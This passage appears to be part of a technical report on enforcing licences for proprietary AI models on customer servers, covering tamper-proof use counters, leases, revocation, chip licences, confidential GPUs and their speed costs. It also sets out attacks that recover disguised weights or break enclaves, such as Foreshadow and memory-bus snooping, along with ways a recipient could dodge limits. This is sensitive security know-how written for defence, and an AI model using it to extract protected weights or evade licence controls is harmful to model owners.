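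For a licence, the owner could let the hospital restore an earlier version of the program or its settings, but not the count. If the limit depends only on the hardware counter, as with a count-limited object, the hospital can restore any backup without a special procedure, because the backup doesn't contain the count.

### Where the counter can be kept

| Place | Time per increment | Writes before it wears out or runs out | Without a connection |
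|---|---|---|---|
| SGX's former counter service | 60–250 ms | About 1.05 million | Works |
| TPM | About 25–100 ms; 2.1 s on one older chip | 300,000 to 1.4 million | Works |
| Replay-protected flash | About 20 ms | About 4.3 billion | Works |
| Group of enclaves (ROTE) | 1–3 ms on a local network | No limit | Needs the other machines |
| Owner's server | One network round trip | No limit | Stops |

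Intel listed enforcing counter-based policies among the uses of the SGX service. The service stored its counters outside the processor, in flash memory shared with the computer's start-up firmware. Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery from the mainboard deleted all the counters. A carefully written program would not run without its counter, so deleting the counter would destroy the licence rather than reset it. Intel no longer supports the service on any platform.

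A TPM is slow, and because it is separate from the processor, the program has to authenticate every message it exchanges with the TPM. The TPM can be in a different machine from the licensed server, and the limit still holds as long as the program always uses the same TPM. An attacker who controls the server can delete the stored value or lock the program out of it. In Kirschte and colleagues' design, the next read then fails and the program stops, so the hospital gets no extra uses.

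Replay-protected flash is a block of memory in some storage chips that accepts only authenticated writes and counts them. Hartono and colleagues prefer it to a TPM because it is faster and lasts much longer. At 2,000 scans a day, 4.3 billion writes would last more than 5,000 years. They based their figures on a small USB computer with such a chip, which suggests that an owner could supply the counter as a separate device with the licence.

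ROTE stores each enclave's counter in the memory of enclaves on other machines. When an enclave restarts, it asks the others for the latest value and compares that with its file. The number of machines needed is

n = f + 2u + 1

where f is the number of compromised processors that the group should tolerate and u the number that may be unreachable or restarting. Tolerating one of each requires four machines. Updates took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network but hundreds of milliseconds between distant sites.

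ROTE's guarantee fails if someone resets the whole group to its initial state. A hospital that owns all four servers could do this in an evening and start again with its first sealed file, though a cloud customer may consider such a reset unlikely. To prevent this, some of the machines would have to be outside the hospital's control, perhaps at other hospitals or at the model owner's office, and the hospital's server would need a connection to them.

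Brandenburger and colleagues' own system has the same limitation. It uses no hardware counter. Each user remembers the number and hash of their last operation, and the enclave detects a rollback if these don't match its state. This works only if the users are honest, and under a licence they all belong to the hospital. The owner could act as one more user and check the history once a month, but would still miss a technician who copied the disk after one check and restored that copy before the next.

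A counter on the owner's server is the hardest for the hospital to tamper with, and it doesn't wear out. But the hospital has to be online to use the model, and offline use is often why it wanted its own copy.

### What current machines offer

According to Burke and colleagues, the main server enclaves, Intel TDX and AMD SEV, lack the trusted monotonic counters that early SGX had, so a program on either needs a TPM, a dedicated security module or an outside counter service. TDX gives the protected virtual machine a sealing key, but software inside the machine has to do the encryption. A confidential GPU doesn't remove the need for a counter, because the program that controls access to the model runs in the CPU enclave beside it.

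Phones are better equipped because the eMMC standard for built-in flash storage, common in phones and other small devices, has included replay-protected memory since version 4.4. A model's owner may still need the phone maker's help to use this memory, because phone makers restrict access to TrustZone.

A TPM is the most practical choice today for the hospital's server. At 2,000 scans a day and one write per scan, it would wear out in five months to two years. If the program reserved uses in blocks of 100, the TPM would last at least 40 years, and the hospital would lose at most 100 uses in each crash.

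## Expiry, renewal and revocation

A counter limits how many scans the hospital can read, but not how long it can keep reading them. If the hospital stops paying in March with 600 uses left, it can still read 600 scans in December, and so can anyone who buys the server. Model owners may therefore want other terms as well.

| Term | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| End date | The model stops on 31 December | A trusted clock, or regular contact with a server that knows the date |
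| Renewal (a lease) | Permission lapses after 24 hours unless the owner renews it | A trusted measure of elapsed time, and a connection at least that often |
| Withdrawal (revocation) | The owner ends permission because the hospital has sold the server | An up-to-date revocation list, and a connection |
| Approved software only | The model runs only in version 3 of the program | A list of approved measurements, and a connection to change it |

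Once a model's weights are published, the owner can't make them expire, require renewal or revoke access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that increasingly capable open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). An enclave gives the owner some of that control, though it takes effect after a delay.

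Restricting the model to approved software is the easiest of the four terms to enforce, because attestation already identifies the program. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* describes a design in which the model's supplier builds the program, leaves out unnecessary packages and disables interactive administrator access. A change to the program or the policy files can cause the key broker to withhold the weights key.

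Withdrawing approval is harder. Suppose version 2 turns out to leak weights. The owner deletes version 2's measurement from the broker's list, so no other machine can get the key for it. But the hospital's server already has a key sealed for version 2, and version 2 can unseal it offline. To stop this, the owner has to revoke a permission the hospital already holds.

### Why an enclave cannot trust the machine's clock

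The recipient controls the machine's clock. If the licence ends on 31 December, then in January a technician can set the server's clock back to 1 December and start the program. The enclave reads the date from the operating system, so it gets the date the technician chose.

A signed timestamp from an outside server is only a partial remedy. The hospital can't forge a timestamp, but it can save one from 1 December and present it in January, and the signature will still be valid. The timestamp therefore proves only that the date is 1 December or later.

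Satellite time has the same weakness. A hospital that controls the antenna could record a genuine signal and play it back a month later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses satellites as a way to locate AI chips. It notes that authenticated signals, such as those of Europe's Galileo system, may be harder to fake than GPS, but that a secure clock near the chip may be necessary to defend against replayed signals.

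The program could also save the latest time it has seen and reject any earlier time, using a hardware counter to protect the saved time from rollback. The hospital then can't turn the clock back, but it can still slow the clock so that it advances only a minute a day.

The owner's server signs the date together with a nonce from the program's request, so the reply can't be older than the request. The program still has to measure how long the reply took to arrive and how much time has passed since.

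Processors measure elapsed time by counting their own clock cycles, but a hypervisor can normally alter the count that a virtual machine sees. AMD's SEV-SNP has an optional feature called Secure TSC that prevents this, and Intel's TDX protects the count too. Neither count gives the date or shows how long the server was switched off. A TPM 2.0 has a clock, which also stops when the power is off. Software can set this clock forward but can set it back only by clearing the chip.

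### How a lease works

With a nonce and a protected count of elapsed time, the program can enforce a lease without knowing the date.

1. The program notes its elapsed time, s, and sends the broker a new attestation and a nonce.
2. The broker checks that the licence is still valid. It signs a reply containing the nonce and the length of the lease, T.
3. The program checks the reply and runs the model until its elapsed time reaches s + T. It then stops unless it has received a newer reply.

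The lease starts at the time of the request, so a hospital that holds back the reply only shortens its own lease. The same method can enforce an end date. If the licence ends in ten hours, the broker grants a ten-hour lease and no further leases after that.

Restarts are a problem because the program cannot determine how long the server was off. The safest approach is to contact the broker before running the model again, but that prevents offline restarts.

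Alternatively, the program could count running time. It would divide a 30-day lease into 720 hours and add one to a hardware counter at the start of each hour. Restarting the server would use up another hour, so the hospital would gain nothing by restarting it often. A server that runs all year would need about 8,760 writes, plus one per restart, so even a TPM that lasts only 300,000 writes could work for more than 30 years. The weakness is that time the server spends switched off doesn't count, so a hospital that runs it eight hours a day could make a 30-day lease last 90 days.

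### Revocation lists

A revocation list names the licences, chips and program versions that the owner no longer accepts. The broker can check it before each key release or renewal. If the enclave checks the list itself, the hospital can withhold new lists and keep supplying an old one whose signature is still valid. The program must therefore reject any list older than a set age, and in effect that age is the length of a lease.

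Login systems have the same problem. In September 2026 the US standards agency NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on access tokens, the signed files that let a user or program into an online service. Some services accept tokens without contacting a central server, and the agencies acknowledge that system-wide revocation is not always possible in that case, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The guidance therefore relies on short lifetimes too. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* reports that access tokens should be valid for an hour at most. That limit is reasonable for cloud services, whose users are online anyway, but a model licensed for offline use needs a longer one.

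### Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026, an open specification for supplying encrypted weights to customers who run their own infrastructure. WCM includes renewal and revocation. The specification has not reached version 1.0. OPAQUE published it with a Python software kit and tests.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and specifies who may unlock them. Its policy lists the accepted measurements of the serving program and the hardware evidence that the key broker must receive. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the broker, both sign the policy. The manifest can also link to a separate signature that shows where the weights came from.

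The hospital's program gets the weights key through the attested exchange described earlier, with a single-use challenge as the nonce. If the policy requires GPU evidence, the program sends that too, and the broker also checks revocation status. In the last step, the broker encrypts the weights key for the attested program. OPAQUE calls this sealing, but it differs from the chip-bound sealing that lets a program restart offline.

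The broker also needs its own record of which manifest to trust. Otherwise the hospital could write a manifest that approves a leaky program, sign it with two keys of its own and present it to the broker, and the signatures would be valid. In OPAQUE's public example, the broker stores the identity of the genuine manifest in advance to prevent this.

After release, the program has to renew its permission on a schedule set by the deployment. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Siddique writes that the deployment team has to connect these rules to the serving program and to "a suitable time source", so WCM still depends on a trusted measure of time. He also cautions that a change of state in the Python software doesn't prove the key is gone from memory. A careful program would wipe the decrypted weights too, in case someone later finds a way to read the enclave.

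#### What the tests cover

The public test suite has 91 cases on four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). The cases cover the manifest's signatures, the release of keys, the rules for a running program and the ancestry of derived models. The reference software passes all of them. Pogorelec reports that the tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A pass therefore shows that the software's logic works as written, but the suite doesn't test any hardware.

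Siddique also ran a small example. The broker released a key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, reporting that the measurement was not on the list. The key was a placeholder, the attestation was synthetic, and the broker and the program ran in the same ordinary Python process.

OPAQUE separately reports that it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. Two independent builds of the software kit also gave identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs are better evidence that the exchange works on real chips. But Pogorelec's account of them covers only the release of the key and doesn't mention a missed renewal, the case that matters most to an owner who wants to withdraw a model. The AMD and Intel runs were also in cloud data centres, where the recipient has no physical access to the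 server.

#### Whether WCM can limit uses

Siddique and Pogorelec describe terms for which program may hold the key, on what hardware and until when, but neither mentions a maximum number of uses. Even without a use limit in the manifest, an owner could enforce one by building a counter into the serving program and listing only that program's measurement, so that the broker would release the key only to a program that counts uses. The broker could also refuse renewal once the program had reported 1,000 uses. The program would still need the hardware protection against rollback and cloning that any offline counter needs.

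### How often to renew

Leases involve the same trade-off as DeepContract's regular checks. With a lease of T hours, a recipient whose access has been revoked can keep using the model for up to T hours, and an honest recipient without a connection loses access within T hours. The enclave can't distinguish the two cases, because a hospital that blocks the network looks the same as one whose network has failed.

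Suppose the hospital reads 2,000 scans a day and loses its connection for six hours. Suppose also that a ship uses a licensed model to diagnose engine faults and has no connection for 21 days.

| Lease | Scans a withdrawn hospital can still read | Hospital offline for 6 hours | Ship offline for 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Up to 83 | Loses the model for at least 5 hours | Loses it for almost the whole voyage |
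| 1 day | Up to 2,000 | Keeps it if the last renewal was less than 18 hours earlier | Loses it for at least 20 days |
| 30 days | Up to 60,000 | Almost always keeps it | Keeps it if the last renewal was less than 9 days before the connection ended |

The hospital can withstand longer outages by renewing its lease before it expires. With a lease of L hours and a renewal every R hours, at least L − R hours remain whenever the connection fails. A one-day lease renewed every hour therefore covers any outage of up to 23 hours. If the owner withdraws permission and the hospital leaves its connection on, the broker can send a signed refusal at the next renewal, and the program stops within an hour. A hospital that blocks the refusal can keep using the model for up to a day. This arrangement seems good for most hospitals.

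The ship needs a month-long lease, or some other way to renew. A renewal takes a few kilobytes, so even a slow satellite link that works once a day would allow a lease of two or three days. The crew could also renew without a live connection, as long as the program allows time for the reply. They could copy the program's request onto another device, send it by whatever means they have and bring back the reply.

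For a ship that can't communicate at all, the owner could combine a 30-day lease with a use limit. The figures in the table assume that a recipient whose access has been withdrawn keeps working at its usual rate, but it might run the model as fast as the machine allows. At half a second per run, that is 172,800 runs a day, or about 5.2 million in 30 days. A limit of 3,000 uses per lease would be enough for a crew that needs 100 a day, and the ship could not exceed it even after the owner withdrew its access.

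Some systems allow a grace period for late renewals. Sirraya Labs' *Lease Cap*, a specification for renewable permissions, includes a limited one because networks fail. If the model runs normally during the grace period, the lease is just longer. It would be more useful if the program warned staff and slowed down, perhaps reading only emergency scans until the connection returned.

If the broker is down for longer than the leases last, all 300 hospitals that license the model lose access to it. The same happens if the owner goes out of business, unless someone else takes over the broker. Fortanix (2026), a security company that offers to run AI labs' proprietary models on customers' premises, says that it groups several servers so that key release is never a single point of failure. It offers the same arrangement for sites with no outside connection. An owner can't withdraw a model from such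 a site until someone carries in a revocation message or the lease ends.

Web certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity, show how often renewals go wrong. The industry is shortening their maximum lifetime so that a compromised certificate stays valid for less time. The maximum fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. In a survey for the certificate company Sectigo, 61% of 500 IT and security leaders reported a certificate-related outage or incident in the past year, and for most of that year the limit was still 398 days. Only 4% had automated more than 90% of their renewals, according to Help Net Security's *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about* (2026). Help Net Security's *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (2026) reports a DigiCert survey in which 34% of companies had suffered an outage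 because a certificate expired.

Both companies sell certificates and benefit from concern about them. Most organisations in DigiCert's survey manage more than 1,000 certificates. The hospital has only one lease to watch, but that lease has to be renewed far more often. The program therefore has to renew it automatically and warn staff long before it ends.

### Licences for chips

When a model licence lapses, the hospital loses access to that model but can still use its server for other work. A chip licence applies to the processor itself, so without a valid one the chip shuts down or runs slowly, whatever software is on it.

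O'Gara and colleagues describe how such licences could work for AI chips, based on an August 2024 workshop. A government might require the licences for chips exported to countries where the risk of theft or illegal resale is high, so that a diverted chip would stop working. Each licence would work offline until the chip had done a set amount of computation.

The design has three parts. The licence is a signed message that states the amount of work allowed. A meter on the chip measures the work done. A throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could track running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory, and modern GPUs already record many of these. In an earlier proposal, summarised by O'Gara and colleagues, James Petrie favours clock cycles because they are fairly easy to count and hard to tamper with.

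The chip has to reject three kinds of improper licence:

- To detect forgeries, it checks the signature with a public key stored in memory that the operator can't change.
- To detect licences issued for other chips, it compares the device number in the licence with its own.
- To detect old licences, it compares the licence number with the last one it used. The paper has the chip reject any lower number. It should also reject an equal one, or the operator could load the latest licence twice.

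The chip must retain the last licence number and the remaining allowance when it loses power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that switching a chip off could let an operator tamper with these mechanisms. This is the same rollback problem, but here the chip maker can build the protected memory into the chip.

| | Model licence | Chip licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The model's owner | A licence provider, perhaps for a government |
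| What a lapse stops | One model | All work on the chip, or most of it |
| What a limit counts | Uses of that model | All the chip's work |
| Whether it keeps the weights secret | Yes, while the enclave is secure | No |

A chip licence can't replace a model licence. The meter doesn't distinguish the hospital's 1,000 permitted scans from its other work, and someone who has copied the weights can run them on any licensed chip.

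A licence for an amount of work also has no fixed end date. If it covers 720 hours at full speed and the meter doesn't count idle time, an operator who uses the chip for an hour a day can keep going for almost two years. Smaller allowances would make the operator renew sooner, but the provider would have to issue more licences, possibly for hundreds of thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues don't settle how large the allowance should be or whether several parties should have to issue licences jointly.

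Intel already uses chip licences for commercial reasons, requiring customers of its On Demand programme to buy a licence to unlock certain features of their processors. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described research on hardware licensing for AI as being at an early stage.

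## Running large models inside the protected boundary

Counting and revocation depend on the model running inside an enclave, and for years large models did not fit. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than 1,500 times the roughly 90 megabytes available in early SGX.

### Whole models on an ordinary processor

MLCapsule's layer-by-layer loading got round that limit but slowed the models down. In tests by Hanzlik and colleagues, the image model VGG-16 took 1.55 times as long as without protection, and MobileNet took 2.16 times as long. These timings are now mainly of historical interest because both models are tiny by current standards and server enclaves have grown since 2018.

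SGX requires running the model without a graphics processor (GPU), which slows it far more. Tests in *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) imply that running a whole model in a laptop's SGX enclave takes roughly 20 to 40 times as long as running it unprotected on the laptop's GPU.

Current server processors can hold much larger models. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama2 language models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, entirely inside SGX and TDX. On a single processor, SGX reduced throughput (the number of tokens produced per second) by 5% to 6%, and TDX by 6% to 11%. The largest model needed the memory of two processors, and it then ran slower than one word every 200 milliseconds, which is roughly the pace at which people read. Intel provided hardware and other support for the study.

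A GPU is much faster than a CPU, but it is expensive and needs many simultaneous requests to keep it busy. When Chrapek and colleagues compared rental prices, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU enclave for small batches, and about the same for batches of 128 requests. A hospital that reads scans one by one with a small model might therefore not need a confidential GPU.

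### Splitting the model

Phones and office computers still have small enclaves and no confidential GPU, so researchers have tried to keep a small secret part of the model in the enclave and run the rest on an ordinary processor.

The simplest split is by layer. DarkneTZ runs the most sensitive layers in TrustZone and leaves the others in ordinary memory, where the recipient can copy them. According to Huang and colleagues, NNSplitter protects only 0.002% of the weights, yet the exposed part scores just 10% without them. But *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) explains that the values substituted for the protected weights stand out from their neighbours. An attacker can find them and retrain only those weights.

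TEESlice avoids this by splitting the model before training. A public model runs on the GPU and small private additions run in the enclave, so the only exposed weights are already public. The owner has to design the model this way from the start, which rules out most existing models.

#### Disguising the weights

Other schemes give the GPU all the weights in disguised form. Most of a language model's work is multiplying an input X by a grid of weights W. The enclave turns W into a disguised grid W̃ and gives that to the GPU, so the recipient can read W̃ but not W. The GPU computes XW̃, then the enclave converts the result into XW and performs the smaller steps between multiplications.

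The conversion must take little computation. If the enclave hides W by adding a grid of random numbers R, it must later subtract XR, and computing XR takes as much work as computing XW. Designers therefore use disguises with a simpler structure, which attackers have repeatedly exploited. These disguises include shuffling the columns of W, multiplying each column by a secret number, and adding a mask built from a few patterns.

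A column of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Shuffling moves the arrows around and multiplying changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. Many companies start with a public model and retrain it on private data, which often leaves the arrows pointing in similar directions. An attack called ArrowMatch compared the disguised columns with those of the public model and worked out the shuffle. Its inventors then proposed a stronger scheme, ArrowCloak, which also turns the arrows:

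w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Here wᵢ is a column of weights, w̄ᵢ is its disguised version, pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers for that column, and v is a secret mask shared by all the columns.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in August 2026 (*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*). Every disguised column contains a multiple of the same v, so they could estimate v from all the columns together and remove it. Their rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs, and the attack didn't need to query the protected model. Using 512 mask directions instead of one reduced the agreement to 48% on one model, but it increased the enclave's workload, and the attack still recovered the correct order of 99.98% of the columns.

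*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness that ArrowCloak shares with two other recent schemes, TSQP and LoRO. The attack uses the public model and a small set of labelled examples to build a close substitute for the protected model rather than an exact copy. The examples typically amount to less than 1% of the original training set, and a recipient can collect them by using the protected model. The researchers also propose stronger disguises but tested them only against their existing attack, so an attack designed for the new disguises might still succeed.

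These attacks rely on a public original, so an owner who trains a model from scratch avoids them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need one. It targets TransLinkGuard, a scheme in which the enclave adds noise to the data it sends to the GPU. To save time, a practical version prepares a fixed set of noise patterns in advance and mixes them differently for each query. Every mixture combines the same few patterns, so an attacker who records enough queries can separate the noise from the data and work out the secret shuffle. The attack works even if the enclave is perfectly secure, and recovering the secrets of one layer of Llama-3 8B took about six minutes.

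#### Amulet and MirageNet

Amulet disguises each grid of weights on both sides:

W̃ = Q⁻¹WS

Q and S are secret random matrices. The enclave disguises the input, the GPU runs the whole model on the disguised data, and the enclave converts the final answer. The enclave and GPU exchange data twice per query, while most earlier disguises need exchanges at every layer. In tests on models up to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, queries took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU. The stored files for larger image models roughly tripled in size.

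Mao and colleagues present a proof that Amulet's disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. The proof treats each layer separately, then argues that combining the layers leaks nothing more. Because adjacent layers are linked through their secret matrices, an owner should have that second step checked before relying on it. The proof also assumes that nobody can read the enclave.

MirageNet applies to image models that slide small filters across a picture. It mixes the real filters with shared random ones, adds decoys and shuffles them all. The enclave keeps the instructions for recovering the correct result. MirageNet kept about 71% of its baseline's throughput. That baseline already combined an enclave and a GPU, so the loss compared with an unprotected GPU could be larger.

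The evidence for MirageNet is thin. Zheng and colleagues tested only small image models and assumed a perfect enclave, and their abstract still contains a note to fill in the main result. MirageNet also calculates the effect of its noise in advance, which may expose it to an attack like the one on TransLinkGuard.

Huang and colleagues' survey includes TZ-LLM, a more promising approach for phones. It runs a whole language model in TrustZone and lets the secure world control the phone's AI processor. It delays the first token by 5% to 28% and slows the following ones by 1% to 5%. No weights leave the protected area, so they don't need a disguise that an attacker could break. The model's owner would still need the phone maker's help to use TrustZone. For a valuable model, getting that help seems a better use of effort than designing another disguise.

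### GPUs with a confidential mode

On servers, a GPU with a confidential mode removes the need to split the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two versions of this design. In one, only the GPU can decrypt the weights, and the CPU passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. In the other, a CPU enclave decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. They warn that attaching an ordinary GPU to a CPU enclave is not fully secure, because data crosses the connection unencrypted.

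NVIDIA's current systems use two protected regions. For the hospital, the weights take the following path:

1. The program in the CPU enclave gets the weights key and decrypts the weights file.
2. It encrypts the weights with a session key that it shares with the GPU and places them in ordinary memory.
3. The GPU fetches the encrypted weights over PCIe, the connection between the two processors, and decrypts them.
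4. Scans and reports cross the same connection in encrypted form.

Tapping the PCIe connection therefore yields only encrypted data. However, Chrapek and colleagues report that the H100 does not encrypt the GPU's own memory, so the decrypted weights sit in memory chips that the recipient physically owns. They say the next generation, Blackwell, does encrypt this memory, but they could not rent one to test. A model owner who fears an attack by a recipient with a well-equipped laboratory should confirm this with NVIDIA.

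#### Attesting the CPU and GPU together

The key broker needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU before it releases the weights key. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture, and the GPU uses it to sign a report on its hardware and firmware. The CPU supplies its own attestation, and NVIDIA's verification service compares both with reference values. This normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. A hospital without a connection can't use an online service, so its program would have to check the GPU's report against stored certificates and reference values. Either way, the owner has to trust that nobody can forge the GPU's report.

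#### Joining several GPUs

Large models need several GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA connects them with a fast link called NVLink. On the H100 this link is unprotected, so a confidential system has to send the data through the CPU, which is much slower. The Blackwell servers HGX B200 and HGX B300 encrypt NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs.

Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory between them, enough for more than a trillion weights at one byte each. The largest models may exceed that and need several servers, but confidential computing can slow the connection between them. Chrapek and colleagues cite a transfer rate of 3 gigabytes a second between rented confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones.

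### What protection costs in speed

In 2026, NVIDIA ran its own tests with Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese open-weight model with 397 billion weights, on an HGX B300. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.0% to 7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens, and by 1.0% to 3.6% with prompts of 8,192. NVIDIA summarises this as "up to 98%" of the unprotected speed, which describes the better results rather than the typical ones.

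*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same B200 server with protection on and off. The performance loss was about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with some standard software. This is a check from outside NVIDIA, although Asad and Grunseid's employer, Confidential.ai, also works in confidential computing.

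| Hardware | Model | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor, SGX | Llama2 | 5–6% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One Intel processor, TDX | Llama2 | 6–11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Llama2, 7 billion weights | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
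| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| HGX B300 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |

The cost comes almost entirely from communication, because the GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed. Each instruction that the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode:

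extra time per step ≈ number of instructions × 12 microseconds

In one test, a model needed about 185 instructions for each step of generating text, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling many instructions into one. Larger batches also spread the delay over more requests, which helps explain why *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the impact on NVIDIA's H200 shrank as batches and prompts grew.

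In confidential mode, standard software can also lose time by waiting for each new token to return from the GPU before it starts the next step. Without protection, it starts the next step while the token is still returning, and software adapted for confidential mode does the same.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes a separate slowdown. It reduced NVLink's data rate by 10% to 18%, so models that exchange a lot of data between GPUs lose more speed. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput. The loss was also smaller for longer answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt. On eight GPUs, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only a few percent for answers of 2,048.

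The hospital's 200-token reports would therefore be an unfavourable case on eight GPUs. But a diagnostic model could well fit on one GPU, where there is no NVLink traffic. With adapted software, a half-second scan would then take perhaps 5 milliseconds longer.

Loading the model is also slower. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted connection between CPU and GPU carried 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second, compared with about 52 without encryption. A 140-gigabyte model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load onto one GPU instead of about 3. The delay matters only after a restart, because the weights stay in the GPU's memory once loaded.

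### Where the use counter sits

When a GPU runs the model, the use counter belongs in the program that accepts requests, which runs in the CPU enclave. The GPU receives instructions to multiply grids of numbers, and these don't show where one scan ends and another begins. One instruction may process 50 scans, while one report may need thousands of instructions. The program in the CPU enclave receives each scan before it joins a batch. It can also communicate with the TPM or other hardware that prevents the count from being reset.

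The program should check the limit and raise the counter before it sends a scan to the GPU. In confidential mode, the hospital can't bypass this check, because the GPU accepts work only over the encrypted channel and the hospital does not have the session key. If the counter were in an ordinary billing program outside the enclave, a technician could easily bypass it by sending scans directly to the model.

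This favours Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design with two protected regions. If only the GPU can read the requests, an ordinary program on the CPU cannot count them reliably, so the GPU would need its own counter. With several servers, one program should keep the count, and the other servers should accept work only from that program.

Split models need the enclave for every query, so the enclave can also count queries. Amulet's enclave, for example, can count inputs as it disguises them. But a recipient who recovers the weights, or builds a close substitute, can run either one without the enclave or its counter.

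Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general program that can load many models and contains no secrets of its own. A licence's usage limit should therefore be in the data that the broker sends with the weights key. If the owner wrote the limit into the program, raising it from 1,000 scans to 2,000 would change the program's measurement, and the owner would have to approve a new version.

They also suggest keeping the key server for especially risky models offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. This would protect the key between restarts, but an offline server can't renew a lease every hour. An owner could use two servers, one that releases keys and is usually offline, and another that stays online and only renews leases.

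### Products and whom they protect

Products that run proprietary models in protected hardware differ in whom they protect. Cirrascale's Gemini server and the AWS service for Claude protect model weights on the customer's premises.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses the same kind of hardware mainly to protect customers' data. Its Model Vault gives each customer a separate copy of a Cohere model, and in September 2026 it added confidential computing at no extra charge. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Model Vault combines an Intel or AMD enclave with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud provider can read customers' data. Every answer comes with an attestation report, and Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that outsiders can check it for leaks. Kerner notes that it is unclear whether the system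 performs a new check for each request or only at start-up.

| Product | Who operates the machine | Main protection | Known metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini through Cirrascale | The customer or Cirrascale | Google's weights from the customer | Optional billing per token |
| Claude through AWS | AWS, in the customer's building | Anthropic's weights; the customer's data stays on site | None known |
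| Cohere Model Vault | Cohere and a cloud provider | The customer's data from Cohere and the cloud provider | None known |

There is no clear evidence that any of these products stops the model after a fixed number of uses. Cirrascale, which bills per token, comes closest, but billing requires only an accurate count, so the customer could keep using the model and pay more.

NVIDIA also publishes a general design for running proprietary models on customers' servers. It protects the model and data while they are in use, but leaves the system's builder to deal with flaws in the model-serving program and the risk that the machine's operator shuts it down. The builder also has to secure storage outside the enclave, which includes adding rollback protection if the model's owner wants a use limit.

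## Attacks on enclaves by software and by physical access

Secret weights, use limits and leases all depend on the enclave. Researchers have broken all three main server enclave designs, SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, sometimes with software alone and sometimes with a small device attached to the server's memory. The hospital administers the server and can open its case, so it has the access that both kinds of attack need.

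### Foreshadow

Foreshadow, a software attack from 2018, affected Intel processors with SGX. To save time, these processors start working on data before checking whether the program may read it. If the check fails, they discard the result, but a trace of the data stays in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. The attack used these traces to read enclave memory and extract an attestation key. It required only the ability to run software on the machine.

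Hanzlik and colleagues, whose MLCapsule ran on SGX, said the attack made the SGX available at the time unfit for use. Intel responded by updating its microcode, the code that controls how a chip carries out instructions, and by changing the hardware of later processors.

An update like this protects a model's owner only if the key broker refuses machines that lack it. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of confidential computing notes that in 2022, vulnerable SGX machines still passed attestation as trusted months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

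### What memory addresses reveal

An enclave encrypts the contents of memory but not the addresses that the processor reads. The operating system or hypervisor helps manage memory, so it can observe which areas a protected program uses. Someone with physical access can read the addresses from the wires between the processor and the memory. Lee, Jung and colleagues did this in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) with an attack called Membuster. Standard memory chips cannot accept encrypted addresses, so no enclave of the time could prevent it. The attacker's record of addresses has gaps, because an address crosses the wires only when the data is not in the processor's caches.

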